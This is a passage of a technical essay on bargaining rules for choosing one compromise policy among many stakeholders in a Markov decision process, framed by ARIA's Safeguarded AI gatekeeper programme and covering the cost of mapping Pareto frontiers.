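# Computing one compromise AI policy for many parties without mapping the Pareto frontier

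## Parties, policies and four rules for choosing a compromise

An AI system that balances an electricity grid or decides which patients a clinic sees first acts for many people who want different things. The system can follow only one policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. Choosing that policy requires a compromise, a kind of problem economists have studied since the 1950s as bargaining theory. Calculating the policy may also take a lot of computation.

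One way to choose a compromise policy is to work out every efficient trade-off first and then pick one. A trade-off is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no party can gain without another losing, and the set of all such trade-offs is the Pareto frontier. The other way is to settle on a rule for compromise in advance, such as "maximise the total benefit", and compute only the policy that the rule selects. This may take much less computation, but the parties never see what else they could have had.

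Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gave a practical reason to care about how hard it is to reach a compromise. Two countries might share one powerful AI system, or a couple might share a household robot. If bargaining over the shared machine's policy is slow or complicated, the parties are more likely to give up and obtain separate machines that compete with each other. Critch warned that this could mean an arms race between countries.

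### The guaranteed-safe design and ARIA's call

The setting is a design that its proponents call guaranteed safe AI. It starts from a world model, a mathematical description of the environment in which the system will act, written so that human experts can audit it. The designers add a safety specification, a formal condition on what happens in that environment, such as an upper bound on the probability that someone is harmed. A verifier then checks a proof that a proposed policy meets the specification. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, called this combination a gatekeeper. In that plan, powerful AI models find the policies and proofs, and a small, trusted checker accepts or rejects them. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so an error in the model can make the deployed system unsafe even if the proof is valid.

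A gatekeeper rejects unsafe policies, but a great many safe ones usually remain. Bargaining is used to choose among them.

Dalrymple wrote the plan for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder whose £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to build such gatekeepers. In October 2024 the agency opened a call for work on the programme's social side, with £3.4 million for two to six teams. The call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), included "quantitative bargaining solutions" for stakeholders whose goals and risk tolerances cannot be reconciled. The agency suggested, among other things, ways to explore the Pareto frontier with multi-objective reinforcement learning and to find a policy that implements the bargaining solution "in a reasonable number of iterations". The call groups these two computations together, but finding the bargaining policy may not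 require exploring the frontier.

ARIA went on to fund six teams. Of the grantees listed on its *Safeguarded AI* page, the closest to the bargaining item is a social-choice project led by Markus Brill on aggregating safety preferences. Members of that team have since co-written papers about acceptance and refusal. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) studied which options a society should consent to at all. They proposed that a minority with shared objections should be able to block a share of the options proportional to its size. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) studied how few yes-or-no questions are enough to find a mixture of deployments that every stakeholder accepts, or to establish that none exists. Neither paper gives a rule for picking one compromise from the acceptable ones. Dong and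 colleagues leave the final choice to a later stage, and Choo and colleagues stop at the first mixture that everyone accepts.

The programme has changed course. By late November 2025 ARIA had cancelled its machine-learning strand. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the needed capabilities anyway. The cancelled strand would have trained the certified policies, so the programme lost its most obvious user of a bargaining algorithm. In a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and turned the programme toward verification tools. In November 2026 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page listed eight new cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million. Ammann still wants quantitative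 bargaining solutions, now including cases where the parties' preferences are only partly known, but the call that funded them has closed and the programme ends in 2027.

### World models, policies and occupancy measures

From here on, the world model is a Markov decision process (MDP) with a finite number $S$ of states and a finite number $A$ of actions. When the system takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, regardless of what happened earlier. There are $n$ parties, and party $i$ has a reward function $R_i(s,a)$ that scores each action in each state. ARIA's programme aims at much richer models, with continuous and even infinite-dimensional state spaces, but the amount of computation required is easiest to state exactly in the finite case.

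A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state. Party $i$'s expected utility from the policy is

$$U_i(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the factor $1-\gamma$ turns the total into an average per step.

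In this set-up, all parties accept the same transition probabilities and differ only in what they want. Critch proved that when two parties also disagree about how the world behaves, a fixed weighted sum of their utility functions is not generally efficient. An efficient policy has to shift priority over time toward the party whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observed. Using a single audited world model avoids this problem if the parties can agree on one.

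The occupancy measure of a policy, $x(s,a)$, is the discounted share of time that the system spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. As Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, set out, expected utility is then a plain weighted sum,

$$U_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R_i(s,a).$$

A toy model from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) is small enough to check this by hand. A corridor has left, middle and right cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place. Entering the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the walk, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A walker who starts on the left and always steps right earns an expected discounted total of 0.857. Under that policy's occupancy measure, the walker spends 12.2 per cent of discounted time in the left cell, 10.7 per cent in the middle cell and the rest in the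 right-hand cell. Only a step from the middle cell can earn the reward, with probability 0.8, so the expected utility per step is $0.107 \times 0.8$, or 0.0857. This equals the discounted total multiplied by $1-\gamma$.

### Why the achievable set is a polytope

The achievable set $\mathcal{U}$ contains every vector of expected utilities $(U_1,\dots,U_n)$ that some admissible policy produces. The difficulty of the later computations depends on the shape of this set, and randomisation helps by making it convex.

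Suppose the system draws a random number before it starts, then permanently follows policy $\pi$ with probability $p$ or $\pi'$ otherwise. Each party's expected utility is then $p\,U_i(\pi) + (1-p)\,U_i(\pi')$. So if two utility vectors are achievable, so is every point on the line segment between them, which makes the achievable set convex. Critch used this kind of lottery to show that the set is a closed convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners.

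The occupancy measure leads to the same conclusion and supplies the equations. A table of nonnegative numbers $x(s,a)$ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a'),$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of the starting state. The equation balances the books: time spent in a state equals time started there plus time flowing in from elsewhere. There are $S$ such equations in $SA$ unknowns, all linear, so the valid tables form a polytope. Each party's utility is a linear function of the table, and a linear map turns a polytope into a polytope.

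A table is easy to turn back into a policy. In each state $s$, the system takes action $a$ with probability $x(s,a)$ divided by the total for that state. The system therefore doesn't need to draw a policy at the start, because a single policy that randomises as it goes along can match the lottery's expected utilities. Suppose one policy spends 90 per cent of its time in a certain state and takes action $a$ there, while another spends 10 per cent of its time in that state and takes action $b$. An even lottery over the two has occupancy 0.45 for $a$ and 0.05 for $b$, so the equivalent single policy takes $a$ in that state nine times out of ten, whereas a state-by-state average of the two policies would take it half the time.

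Randomising between options can produce a compromise that every party accepts, even when no single option does. Choo and colleagues give an example with three stakeholders and three candidate deployments, scored from 0 to 1. The stakeholders require scores of at least 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3 respectively, and no single deployment meets all three minimums. A lottery that uses the deployments with probabilities 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15 gives expected scores of 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, so everyone accepts it. Choo and colleagues point out that companies already do something similar when they route most traffic to a strong but risky model and the rest to a robust fallback.

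A safety bound fits into the same equations. Let $h(s,a)$ be the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ causes harm. The specification then adds one more linear constraint,

$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,h(s,a) \le \delta,$$

and the effect is to slice the polytope with a flat cut. What remains is still a polytope. For $\delta$ to bound the true probability of harm, $x$ must count undiscounted visits during a run of fixed length that stops at the first harm, since discounting would make late accidents look cheap. The state must then include a clock, which multiplies the number of states by the length of the run. Dalrymple's own example of a specification asks for more. It bounds the probability of harm that would not have happened had the AI done nothing, and to express that in an MDP one would have to enlarge the model again so that it tracks the do-nothing world alongside the real one.

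When policies are mixed by lottery, a safety bound on the mixture limits only the average probability of harm. If one policy causes harm with probability 3 per cent and another with probability 0.5 per cent, a bound of 1 per cent allows any lottery that puts at most a fifth of its weight on the first. But if the lottery selects the first policy, the system runs with a 3 per cent probability of harm. A regulator who objects to that must apply the bound to every deterministic policy before mixing, and loses the convenience of a single linear constraint. The same distinction matters for fairness. In *Welfarist Control Design*, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish equality of expected outcomes from equality of the outcomes people actually receive. All four rules below concern only expected outcomes.

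Convexity also means that every point on the frontier maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utilities for some choice of weights, called its supporting weights. Once the weights are fixed, the weighted sum is a single reward function, $\sum_i w_i R_i$, and finding the best policy for it is a standard planning problem that software has handled for decades. One run of such a planner is a single-objective solve, the unit of computation from here on. Without a safety constraint, the planner need only consider deterministic policies because, as Garrido-Merchán notes, a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner. A safety constraint creates new corners, some of which are mixtures of two deterministic policies.

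### The four rules

The definitions use two reference points. The disagreement point $d = (d_1,\dots,d_n)$ lists what each party gets if they adopt no joint policy, which in practice often means the present system stays in place. The ideal point $m = (m_1,\dots,m_n)$ lists the most each party could get if the policy served that party alone, so $m_i$ is the largest value of $u_i$ in the achievable set. Usually no single policy gives every party its maximum.

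| Rule | Policy it picks from $\mathcal{U}$ | Must utility units be comparable? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | maximises $\sum_i u_i$ | yes |
| Egalitarian | maximises $\min_i (u_i - d_i)$ | yes |
| Nash | maximises $\prod_i (u_i - d_i)$, with every $u_i \ge d_i$ | no |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | satisfies $u_i - d_i = t\,(m_i - d_i)$ for every $i$, with $t$ as large as possible | no |

The utilitarian rule does not use the disagreement point, so it can leave a party worse off than with no deal. Designers can prevent this by requiring $u_i \ge d_i$ for every party, which adds $n$ linear constraints. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule treats the ideal point as a fair claim and gives each party the same fraction of the distance from disagreement to ideal.

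Hall and colleagues show how widely such rules can differ on one engineering problem. Several households with solar panels share a local grid that cannot take all their power, so the operator must curtail some of it. Minimising the total curtailment is the utilitarian choice, and it suits a legal mandate to use as much renewable energy as possible. Minimising the largest single curtailment treats the grid as a public good to which everyone has equal access. The operator can also maximise the sum of the logarithms of accepted power, which is the Nash rule with zero generation as the disagreement point, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. This rule never shuts a household out completely, which matters to anyone deciding whether to invest in panels.

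Three of the four rules belong to one family. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) works with a class of averages that, applied to the gains $g_i = u_i - d_i$, reads

$$W_\alpha(g) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i^{\,1-\alpha}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this mean is the ordinary average, and maximising it gives the utilitarian policy. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, which the Nash policy maximises. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the smallest gain counts. Raising $\alpha$ therefore gives more weight to whoever gains least. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is not in this family because it also depends on the ideal point.

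The last column of the table often determines which rule is usable. Utilities have no natural unit, so multiplying a party's reward function by 3, or adding a constant to it, does not change which policies that party prefers. Alamdari and colleagues stress that this is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one, because a reward function inferred from somebody's behaviour is known only up to such changes.

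Suppose two parties have a disagreement point of $(0,0)$ and face a straight choice between policies worth $(5,2)$ and $(3,3)$. The first policy has the larger sum of gains, 7 to 6, and the second has the larger minimum gain, 3 to 2. If the second party's utility is recorded in units a third of the size, the policies are worth $(5,6)$ and $(3,9)$. The second policy now has the larger sum, 12 to 11, and the first has the larger minimum gain, 5 to 3, so the change of units reverses the choice under both rules. The Nash rule selects the first policy in either case, because the product of gains is 10 against 9 before the change and 30 against 27 after it. Fractions of ideal gains do not change either, because the unit cancels.

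This requires subtracting the disagreement point. Alamdari and colleagues count Nash welfare among the measures that depend on the scale of the rewards. That is true of the plain product $\prod_i u_i$, where adding a constant to one party's utility can change which policy wins. The product of gains doesn't have this problem, because the constant cancels when the disagreement point is subtracted.

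Rescaling everyone's utility by its range before adding, a possible repair for the utilitarian rule, can make the ranking of two outcomes depend on a third. Hall and colleagues give an example using costs, so lower is better. Outcome x costs two agents $(2,4)$, y costs them $(4,2)$ and z costs them $(3,3)$. After rescaling, x and y tie. If z is changed to $(1,8)$, x beats y, although neither x nor y has changed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has the same feature, because a policy that nobody would choose as a compromise can still raise one party's ideal and so change the outcome. Whether this is a flaw is disputed, since someone who thinks a party's best prospects are part of its legitimate claim will not object to it.

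### Three sizes to keep apart

The first is the number of deterministic policies. A deterministic policy picks one of $A$ actions in each of $S$ states, so there are $A^S$ of them. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is about $10^{60}$, too many for any computer to list. This makes it infeasible to rank all the policies and hold a vote, an approach that Alamdari and colleagues describe and dismiss as impractical.

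The world model is far smaller. The occupancy equations have $SA$ unknowns, which is 400 in the same example, and a laptop solves linear problems of that size immediately. The $10^{60}$ policies are still there as possible corners of the polytope, but a solver that computes a compromise directly never has to list them. It does have to handle all $SA$ unknowns, and $SA$ can also be enormous. A grid with 30 switches, each open or closed, has about a billion states.

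The last quantity is the number of parties, $n$. Each new party adds one more linear function of the same occupancy measure. This doesn't change the polytope of occupancy measures, but it adds a dimension to the achievable set, which can make the set's frontier much more complicated.

### A running example

Three parties share a system with four deterministic policies. If they fail to agree, the system stays off and everyone gets 0, so the disagreement point is $(0,0,0)$.

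| Policy | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| P2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| P3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| P4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The smallest world model that produces this table has one state and four actions. P1, P2 and P3 each serve one party alone, and P4 gives something to all three. The ideal point is $(12,6,4)$. The parties may choose any lottery over the four policies, so the achievable set is a tetrahedron.

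Only two of those faces make up the Pareto frontier. An even lottery over P1 and P2 is worth $(6,3,0)$, while P4 is worth $(6,4,1)$, which is as good for party 1 and better for the other two. Similarly, any lottery that uses both P1 and P2 can be improved by moving a small probability $\varepsilon$ from each of them to P4. Party 1's value stays the same, and parties 2 and 3 each gain $2\varepsilon$. So an efficient lottery never puts weight on both P1 and P2, which leaves the triangles P1P3P4 and P2P3P4.

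Every point of these two triangles is in fact efficient. All four policies satisfy

$$4u_1 + 3u_2 + 12u_3 \le 48 \quad\text{and}\quad u_1 + 12u_2 + 18u_3 \le 72,$$

with equality in the first for P1, P3 and P4, and in the second for P2, P3 and P4. Lotteries inherit both inequalities. Since every coefficient is positive, anything that improved on a point of the first triangle for one party, without hurting another, would push the left-hand side above 48, and no lottery can do that. The second triangle works in the same way with 72. The two triangles meet along the edge from P3 to P4.

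Efficiency alone does little to narrow the choice. P1 lies on the frontier even though parties 2 and 3 get nothing from it. An even lottery over P1 and P3, worth $(6,0,2)$, also lies on the frontier, though it leaves party 2 no better off than if the system had never been switched on.

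## The cost of mapping the whole Pareto frontier

In the three-party example, a few lines of algebra were enough to find the whole frontier. A real system's frontier is harder to map because of its size, though designers have good reasons to want it. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, give two. When preferences change, someone who already has the frontier can pick a new policy from it without planning again. The frontier also stays the same when a party's utility changes units, whereas the policy that maximises a fixed weighted sum can change.

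### What an exact map contains

An exact map lists the frontier's vertices (its corners) and its faces, which are the edges between vertices, the flat polygons bounded by those edges, and their higher-dimensional counterparts. Without a safety constraint, every vertex is the utility vector of a deterministic policy. The faces show which mixtures of those policies are efficient.

With two parties, the frontier is a chain of line segments, so you can construct it by sorting the vertices and joining each to the next. With three or more parties, a list of the vertices doesn't show which lotteries over them are efficient. In the running example, all four policies are vertices of the frontier, but a lottery over P1 and P2 is inefficient.

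Li and colleagues give a test for whether a face of the polytope is efficient. Each facet, or flat side, of the polytope has a normal vector that points straight out of it. A face lies on the frontier exactly when the normals of the facets that meet there can be combined, using nonnegative multipliers, into a vector with only positive entries. Those entries are supporting weights for the face. In the running example, the two facets that meet along the edge from P1 to P2 have normals $(1,2,-2)$ and $(-1,-2,-3)$. The third entry is negative in both, so no such combination exists and the edge is off the frontier. The edge from P3 to P4 lies between facets with normals $(4,3,12)$ and $(1,12,18)$. Both normals already have only positive entries, so this edge is on the frontier.

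The frontier can have an awkward shape even in a tiny model. Li and colleagues give an example with four states, three actions and three objectives in which one efficient vertex lies on no efficient facet, and only one edge connects it to the rest of the frontier.

### Huge frontiers with only two parties

One might hope that two parties would always have a manageable frontier, since it is only a chain of segments. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, proved otherwise. In their setting each objective is the probability of some event, for example that a server eventually answers every request from a particular client. They constructed world models with $S$ states and two such objectives whose frontiers have

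$$S^{\,\Omega(\log S)}$$

vertices. The $\Omega$ means that the exponent is at least some constant times $\log S$. Because the exponent itself grows with the model, the count eventually overtakes $S^2$, $S^{10}$ and every other fixed power of $S$. To give a sense of scale, an exponent of exactly $\log_2 S$ would mean about $10^{30}$ vertices for a model with 1,024 states. No algorithm that writes out all the vertices can run in polynomial time on such models, however cleverly it finds them.

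The proof uses a problem from route planning, in which a traveller crosses a road network in $L$ steps and every road has a travel time $c$ and a toll $d$. Graph theorists already knew of networks in which the trade-off between total time and total toll has this many corners. Etessami and colleagues turned such a network into an MDP, with junctions as states and roads as actions, and added two end states, red and blue. One party wants the system to end in red and the other in blue.

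Suppose the system is at a junction that takes $i$ steps to reach, and picks a road with time $c$. It moves on to the next junction with probability 1/2. It jumps to red with probability

$$r = \frac{2^i\,(2h-c)}{8h\,2^L},$$

where $h$ is the largest cost of any road, and to blue with the probability that the same formula gives for the toll $d$. Otherwise the run ends in neither. Since the system gets as far as step $i$ with probability $1/2^i$, the factor $2^i$ cancels, and a minute of travel time lowers the total probability of red by the same amount wherever on the route it falls.

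A two-step network with $h = 10$ shows the cancellation. A route whose roads take 4 and then 6 minutes reaches red with probability $0.05 + \tfrac12 \times 0.0875 = 0.09375$. A route whose roads take 7 and then 3 minutes has the same probability, $0.040625 + \tfrac12 \times 0.10625 = 0.09375$, because only the total of 10 minutes matters. The fastest route is therefore the best policy for red and the cheapest is the best for blue, and every corner of the time–toll trade-off becomes a vertex of the frontier. Discounting does not make the frontier easier to map, because a factor slightly larger than $2^i$ cancels the discount as well.

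The same paper shows that even when the frontier is too large to write down, one can quickly check whether some policy gives each party at least a specified utility. Etessami and colleagues do this with one linear program, which consists of the flow equations for the model plus one minimum-utility constraint per party. The time it takes is polynomial in the size of the model and the number of minimums together.

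With more parties, even simple problems can have large frontiers. Suppose $n$ parties form $n/2$ pairs, and each pair disagrees on one yes-or-no decision that affects nobody else. One member benefits from "yes" and the other from "no". Every combination of answers is efficient, because any change that helps one party hurts the other member of its pair. The frontier therefore has $2^{n/2}$ vertices, which is 1,024 for 20 parties and about a billion for 60. A world model with $n/2$ states and two actions in each is enough to produce it. For any fixed weights, though, a planner only has to choose the answer that benefits the member of each pair with more weight, which takes very little computation.

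### An approximate map and its boxes

Nobody needs a billion vertices if a few hundred points come close to all of them. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000), in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, showed that under very general conditions a fairly small approximate frontier exists. An $\varepsilon$-approximate frontier is a set of achievable utility vectors such that, for every achievable vector $u$, the set contains some $t$ with

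$$u_i \le (1+\varepsilon)\,t_i \quad\text{for every party } i.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for any policy the parties might want, the map contains one under which each party would need at most 10 per cent more utility to do as well.

The construction divides utility space into boxes whose sides grow by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. If the utilities run from 0.01 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the cuts fall at 0.01, 0.011, 0.0121 and so on. Two points in the same box differ by a factor of at most 1.1 for every party, so one of them can stand in for the other. The number of steps needed to get from the lowest utility to the highest is

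$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(u_{\max}/u_{\min})}{\ln(1+\varepsilon)} \right\rceil = \left\lceil \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 1.1} \right\rceil = 49.$$

That makes $49^n$ boxes for $n$ parties, but the map needs far fewer points. The boxes can be grouped into columns, where boxes in the same column agree on the first $n-1$ parties and differ only in the last. The point in each column that is best for the last party can represent the whole column, because it is at least as good as the others for that party and within a factor of 1.1 of them for everybody else. This leaves at most $49^{n-1}$ points, which is about 2,400 for three parties and about $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ for ten.

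Each of those points requires solving one linear program, which maximises the last party's utility subject to minimums for the others. A computer solving a thousand of these programs per second would need about 50,000 years to finish the ten-party map. Even a coarser grid with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which has 12 steps per party, requires about five billion programs for ten parties.

Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015), in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, reached bounds of the same form for a more demanding problem, optimising average rewards while also guaranteeing minimum outcomes with a stated probability. In one of their examples, a premium download service must average 10 megabits per second, and 95 per cent of its connections must run at 5 or more. Their algorithm approximates the frontier in time polynomial in the size of the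 model and in $1/\varepsilon$ but exponential in the number of objectives. Checking whether a given vector is achievable takes time that is also polynomial in the number of objectives, except when each objective has its own probability threshold.

The box count is a worst case, because it assumes that the frontier passes through every column and ignores lotteries. In the running example, four policies and the lotteries over them describe the frontier exactly, without a grid. The count also depends on where utility is zero, since "within 10 per cent" is a tiny margin for a party whose gain is close to zero. P1 gives parties 2 and 3 zero utility, so a grid of growing boxes that starts at 0.01 can't include it. The designers would have to add a box for all utilities below 0.01.

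### Building the map one solve at a time

A practical algorithm adds points only where they are needed to approximate the frontier. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) presents one that is built into PRISM, a widely used program for verifying probabilistic systems. Each single-objective solve finds a point on the frontier and proves that no achievable point lies beyond the line through it perpendicular to the weight vector. The known points and their mixtures bound the frontier from the inside, while the lines bound it from the outside. The algorithm repeats four steps until the two bounds nearly meet.

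1. Pick weights for the parties, starting with all the weight on one party and then all of it on the other.
2. Run the planner on the weighted sum of rewards.
3. Add the resulting point to the inner bound and its line to the outer bound.
4. Find a place where the gap between the bounds exceeds a chosen tolerance, and take as the next weights those that separate the far corner of the gap from the known points by the widest margin.

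One example is a small model from Etessami and colleagues with three actions, worth $(0.6, 0)$, $(0, 0.8)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ to parties 1 and 2. The first two solves return $(0.6, 0)$ and $(0, 0.8)$, which shows that party 1 can get at most 0.6 and party 2 at most 0.8. The far corner of the gap is therefore $(0.6, 0.8)$. The weights $4/7$ and $3/7$ best separate this corner from the two known points, and a solve with them returns $(0.5, 0.5)$. This leaves a smaller gap on each side of the new point. One solve in each gap returns nothing better than the known points, so the frontier consists of two segments and the algorithm stops after five solves.

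Each solve after the first two either finds a new vertex or confirms that a segment between two known vertices is an edge. A two-party frontier with $V$ vertices therefore takes at most $2V-1$ solves, and fewer if the tolerance lets the algorithm stop early. The theorem of Etessami and colleagues means that $V$ can be enormous. Forejt and colleagues acknowledge an exponential worst case, but their benchmarks took few solves.

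Forejt and colleagues' largest test of how much computation a third objective adds used a team-formation protocol, in which agents group together to carry out tasks. With two objectives, the planner maximised the probability of completing a first task and the expected size of the team that succeeds. The third objective was the probability of completing a second task. They compared the time needed to map the frontier with the time needed for a single query, which maximises one objective subject to minimums for the rest and so returns one policy. The number of solves is in brackets.

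| States | Objectives | Single query | Frontier map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,475 | 2 | 0.21 s (4) | 0.24 s (7) |
| 12,475 | 3 | 0.18 s (3) | 1.39 s (57) |
| 96,665 | 2 | 1.08 s (4) | 1.72 s (7) |
| 96,665 | 3 | 1.77 s (5) | 14.55 s (61) |
| 907,993 | 2 | 5.66 s (2) | 12.66 s (6) |
| 907,993 | 3 | 9.49 s (2) | 141.76 s (57) |

In the largest model, mapping the frontier took eleven times as long with three objectives instead of two, while the single query took 1.7 times as long. Almost all of the extra mapping time came from additional solves, since the time per solve rose only from 2.1 to 2.5 seconds. Model size hardly affected the number of solves. The largest model has 73 times as many states as the smallest, but both needed 57 solves to map three objectives.

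With two parties, mapping the whole frontier can be worth the extra time. In a scheduling problem with about 2.5 million states, where the objectives were completion time and energy use, a single query took 3,939 seconds. The whole frontier, which would show the designers every trade-off, took 5,362 seconds, about a third longer.

The 57 points are also far fewer than the box bound of about 2,400, even though the tolerance was only 0.0001. These benchmarks are evidence that real frontiers can be much simpler than the worst case. They are weak evidence about ten or a hundred parties, because the implementation handles at most three objectives, though Forejt and colleagues say the method extends in theory to any number. Temporal specifications, such as a deadline for finishing a task, can also enlarge the state space, but that makes single queries need more computation too.

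### Walking from vertex to vertex

The algorithm of Forejt and colleagues starts a new planning problem for each point. Li and colleagues run the planner only once, with any positive weights, to find a first vertex, and then walk along the edges of the frontier until they have visited every other vertex.

Li and colleagues proved that two deterministic policies at opposite ends of an edge differ in the action they take in just one state, so the walk needs to examine only $S(A-1)$ policies from any vertex, compared with $A^S$ deterministic policies in total. They also proved that every efficient vertex, unless it is the only one, has an efficient edge leading to another, so the walk cannot get stuck.

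At each vertex, the algorithm evaluates every policy that differs from the current one in a single state and discards any that another of these policies dominates. It then finds the facets that the remaining policies form around the current vertex, applies the test on normal vectors, and adds any new efficient vertices to a queue. It stops when the queue is empty.

In the running example, equal weights make P1 the starting point because its utilities have the largest sum. The example has only one state, so each of the other three policies is one change away from P1. The triangle P1P3P4 passes the test, so the algorithm adds P3 and P4 to the queue. The edge from P1 to P2 fails, so it doesn't add P2 yet. When the algorithm reaches P3 or P4, it finds P2 through the triangle P2P3P4. It has then found both triangles after a single solve.

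The walk saves less computation than "a single solve" suggests. Li and colleagues estimate that solving one planning problem takes on the order of $S^4A + S^3A^2$ operations, and evaluating one policy takes $S^3$ for each objective. The walk evaluates about $SA$ policies at every vertex, so each vertex takes $S^4A$ operations per objective, roughly as much computation as the solve it replaces. The walk mainly avoids the work of choosing the next weights, which grows quickly as the list of known points gets longer. In tests with four objectives and only five or eight states, a standard method that chooses weights this way slowed sharply as the number of actions rose, while the walk's running time stayed manageable.

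The running time of both methods depends on the number of vertices. Li and colleagues counted the vertices for three objectives in models with 10 to 50 states ($S$) and 10 to 20 actions ($A$), and found that the total grew roughly as $S^3A$. Doubling the number of states thus produces about eight times as many vertices, and each takes about 16 times as long to process, so the whole map takes about 128 times as long. A single solve takes about 16 times as long. The vertex count grows much faster here than in the PRISM benchmarks, where the number of points hardly changed. This is probably partly because Forejt and colleagues stop within a tolerance, while an exact map has to include every tiny facet.

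The one-state rule also has conditions. It holds for almost all transition probabilities and rewards, meaning that randomly drawn values would satisfy it with probability 1. Exact ties can break it, which is a risk in hand-written world models because they contain many zeros and repeated values. The proof also assumes that the system could start in any state, and it doesn't cover safety constraints, which create vertices that no deterministic policy produces. Designers could treat the probability of harm as another objective and impose the bound afterwards, but this adds a dimension.

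### Tests with five objectives

Most experiments on multi-objective planning stop at two or three objectives. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes up to five, using a simulated city that must divide resources such as water, food and labour among competing demands. It tests learning methods that train one neural network to produce a different policy for each set of weights on the objectives. It draws the frontier by feeding the network an evenly spaced grid of weights and recording what each resulting policy achieves.

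The grid grows quickly with the number of parties. If weights come in steps of 0.1 and add up to 1, there are 66 combinations for three parties, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. Running a trained network takes much less computation than solving a planning problem, which makes a thousand combinations manageable, but the quality of the points suffered. One method, Pareto Set Learning, had the widest coverage on most of the problems. On three of the five-objective problems, however, 84, 91 and 78 per cent of its points were no better for any objective, and worse for at least one, than another point from the same network.

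Sparse rewards, as well as the number of objectives, may be a cause. In two of these three problems, rewards were very sparse, and an objective might give no reward until production passed a threshold. Whatever the cause, a party that looked up its favourite trade-off on such a map would usually find an inefficient policy. It would also be hard to tell what the map had missed, because Jiang and colleagues could compute the true frontier only in the simpler problems, by enumerating every allocation.

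### Many parties with few underlying concerns

A large number of parties does not always mean a large map. Suppose that every party's reward function is a combination of the same $k$ basic ones,

$$R_i(s,a) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{ij}\,B_j(s,a).$$

Ten thousand people who depend on a clinic might care only about waiting times, cost and the number of medical errors, but disagree about how much each matters. Expected utility is linear in the occupancy measure, so if $V_j(\pi)$ is the expected value of the basic reward $B_j$ under policy $\pi$, then

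$$U_i(\pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{ij}\,V_j(\pi).$$

Three numbers per policy now determine all ten thousand utilities. The achievable set lies in a ten-thousand-dimensional space, but it is a linear image of a three-dimensional polytope, so it and its frontier have at most three dimensions. Similarly, any weights $w_i$ on the parties give the planner the same objective as weights $\sum_i w_i c_{ij}$ on the $k$ basic rewards.

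When no coefficient $c_{ij}$ is negative, the designers can map the basic rewards, and the number of parties doesn't matter. A map that is accurate to within 10 per cent for every basic reward is then accurate to within 10 per cent for every party. For ten parties and three basic rewards, the map needs at most about 2,400 boxes instead of $1.6 \times 10^{15}$.

Negative coefficients mean that some parties want less of what others want more of. Suppose the only basic quantity is the brightness of the street lights. If everyone wants more light, only the brightest setting is efficient, but if some residents want more and others want less, every setting is efficient because any change hurts someone. When coefficients can be negative, the designers must therefore map the whole achievable set of the basic rewards, including parts that would be inefficient if everyone agreed on which direction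 was better. This set still has only $k$ dimensions, but its exact map can be huge even at $k = 2$, by the theorem of Etessami and colleagues.

The combinations can be approximate. If a party's true reward differs from its approximation by at most $\eta$ for every state and action, the party's expected utility is off by at most $\eta$ under every policy, because the entries of an occupancy measure add up to 1. If a survey showed that three or four factors explain people's preferences well, that would justify a map in three or four dimensions, with a known margin of error.

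This works when the parties judge the same public outcomes, but not when each party mainly cares about its own share. For example, each household with solar panels on a congested grid wants the operator to accept its own power, so no short list of shared concerns can replace the households' separate wishes. In that case $k$ equals $n$, and mapping the full frontier takes as much computation as before.

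## Computing the utilitarian and egalitarian policies

Designers who have already settled on the utilitarian rule can skip the map altogether, even when every household on the grid cares only about its own panels. They can do so because the sum of the parties' utilities equals the expected utility of one summed reward function:

$$\sum_i U_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\Big(\sum_i R_i(s,a)\Big).$$

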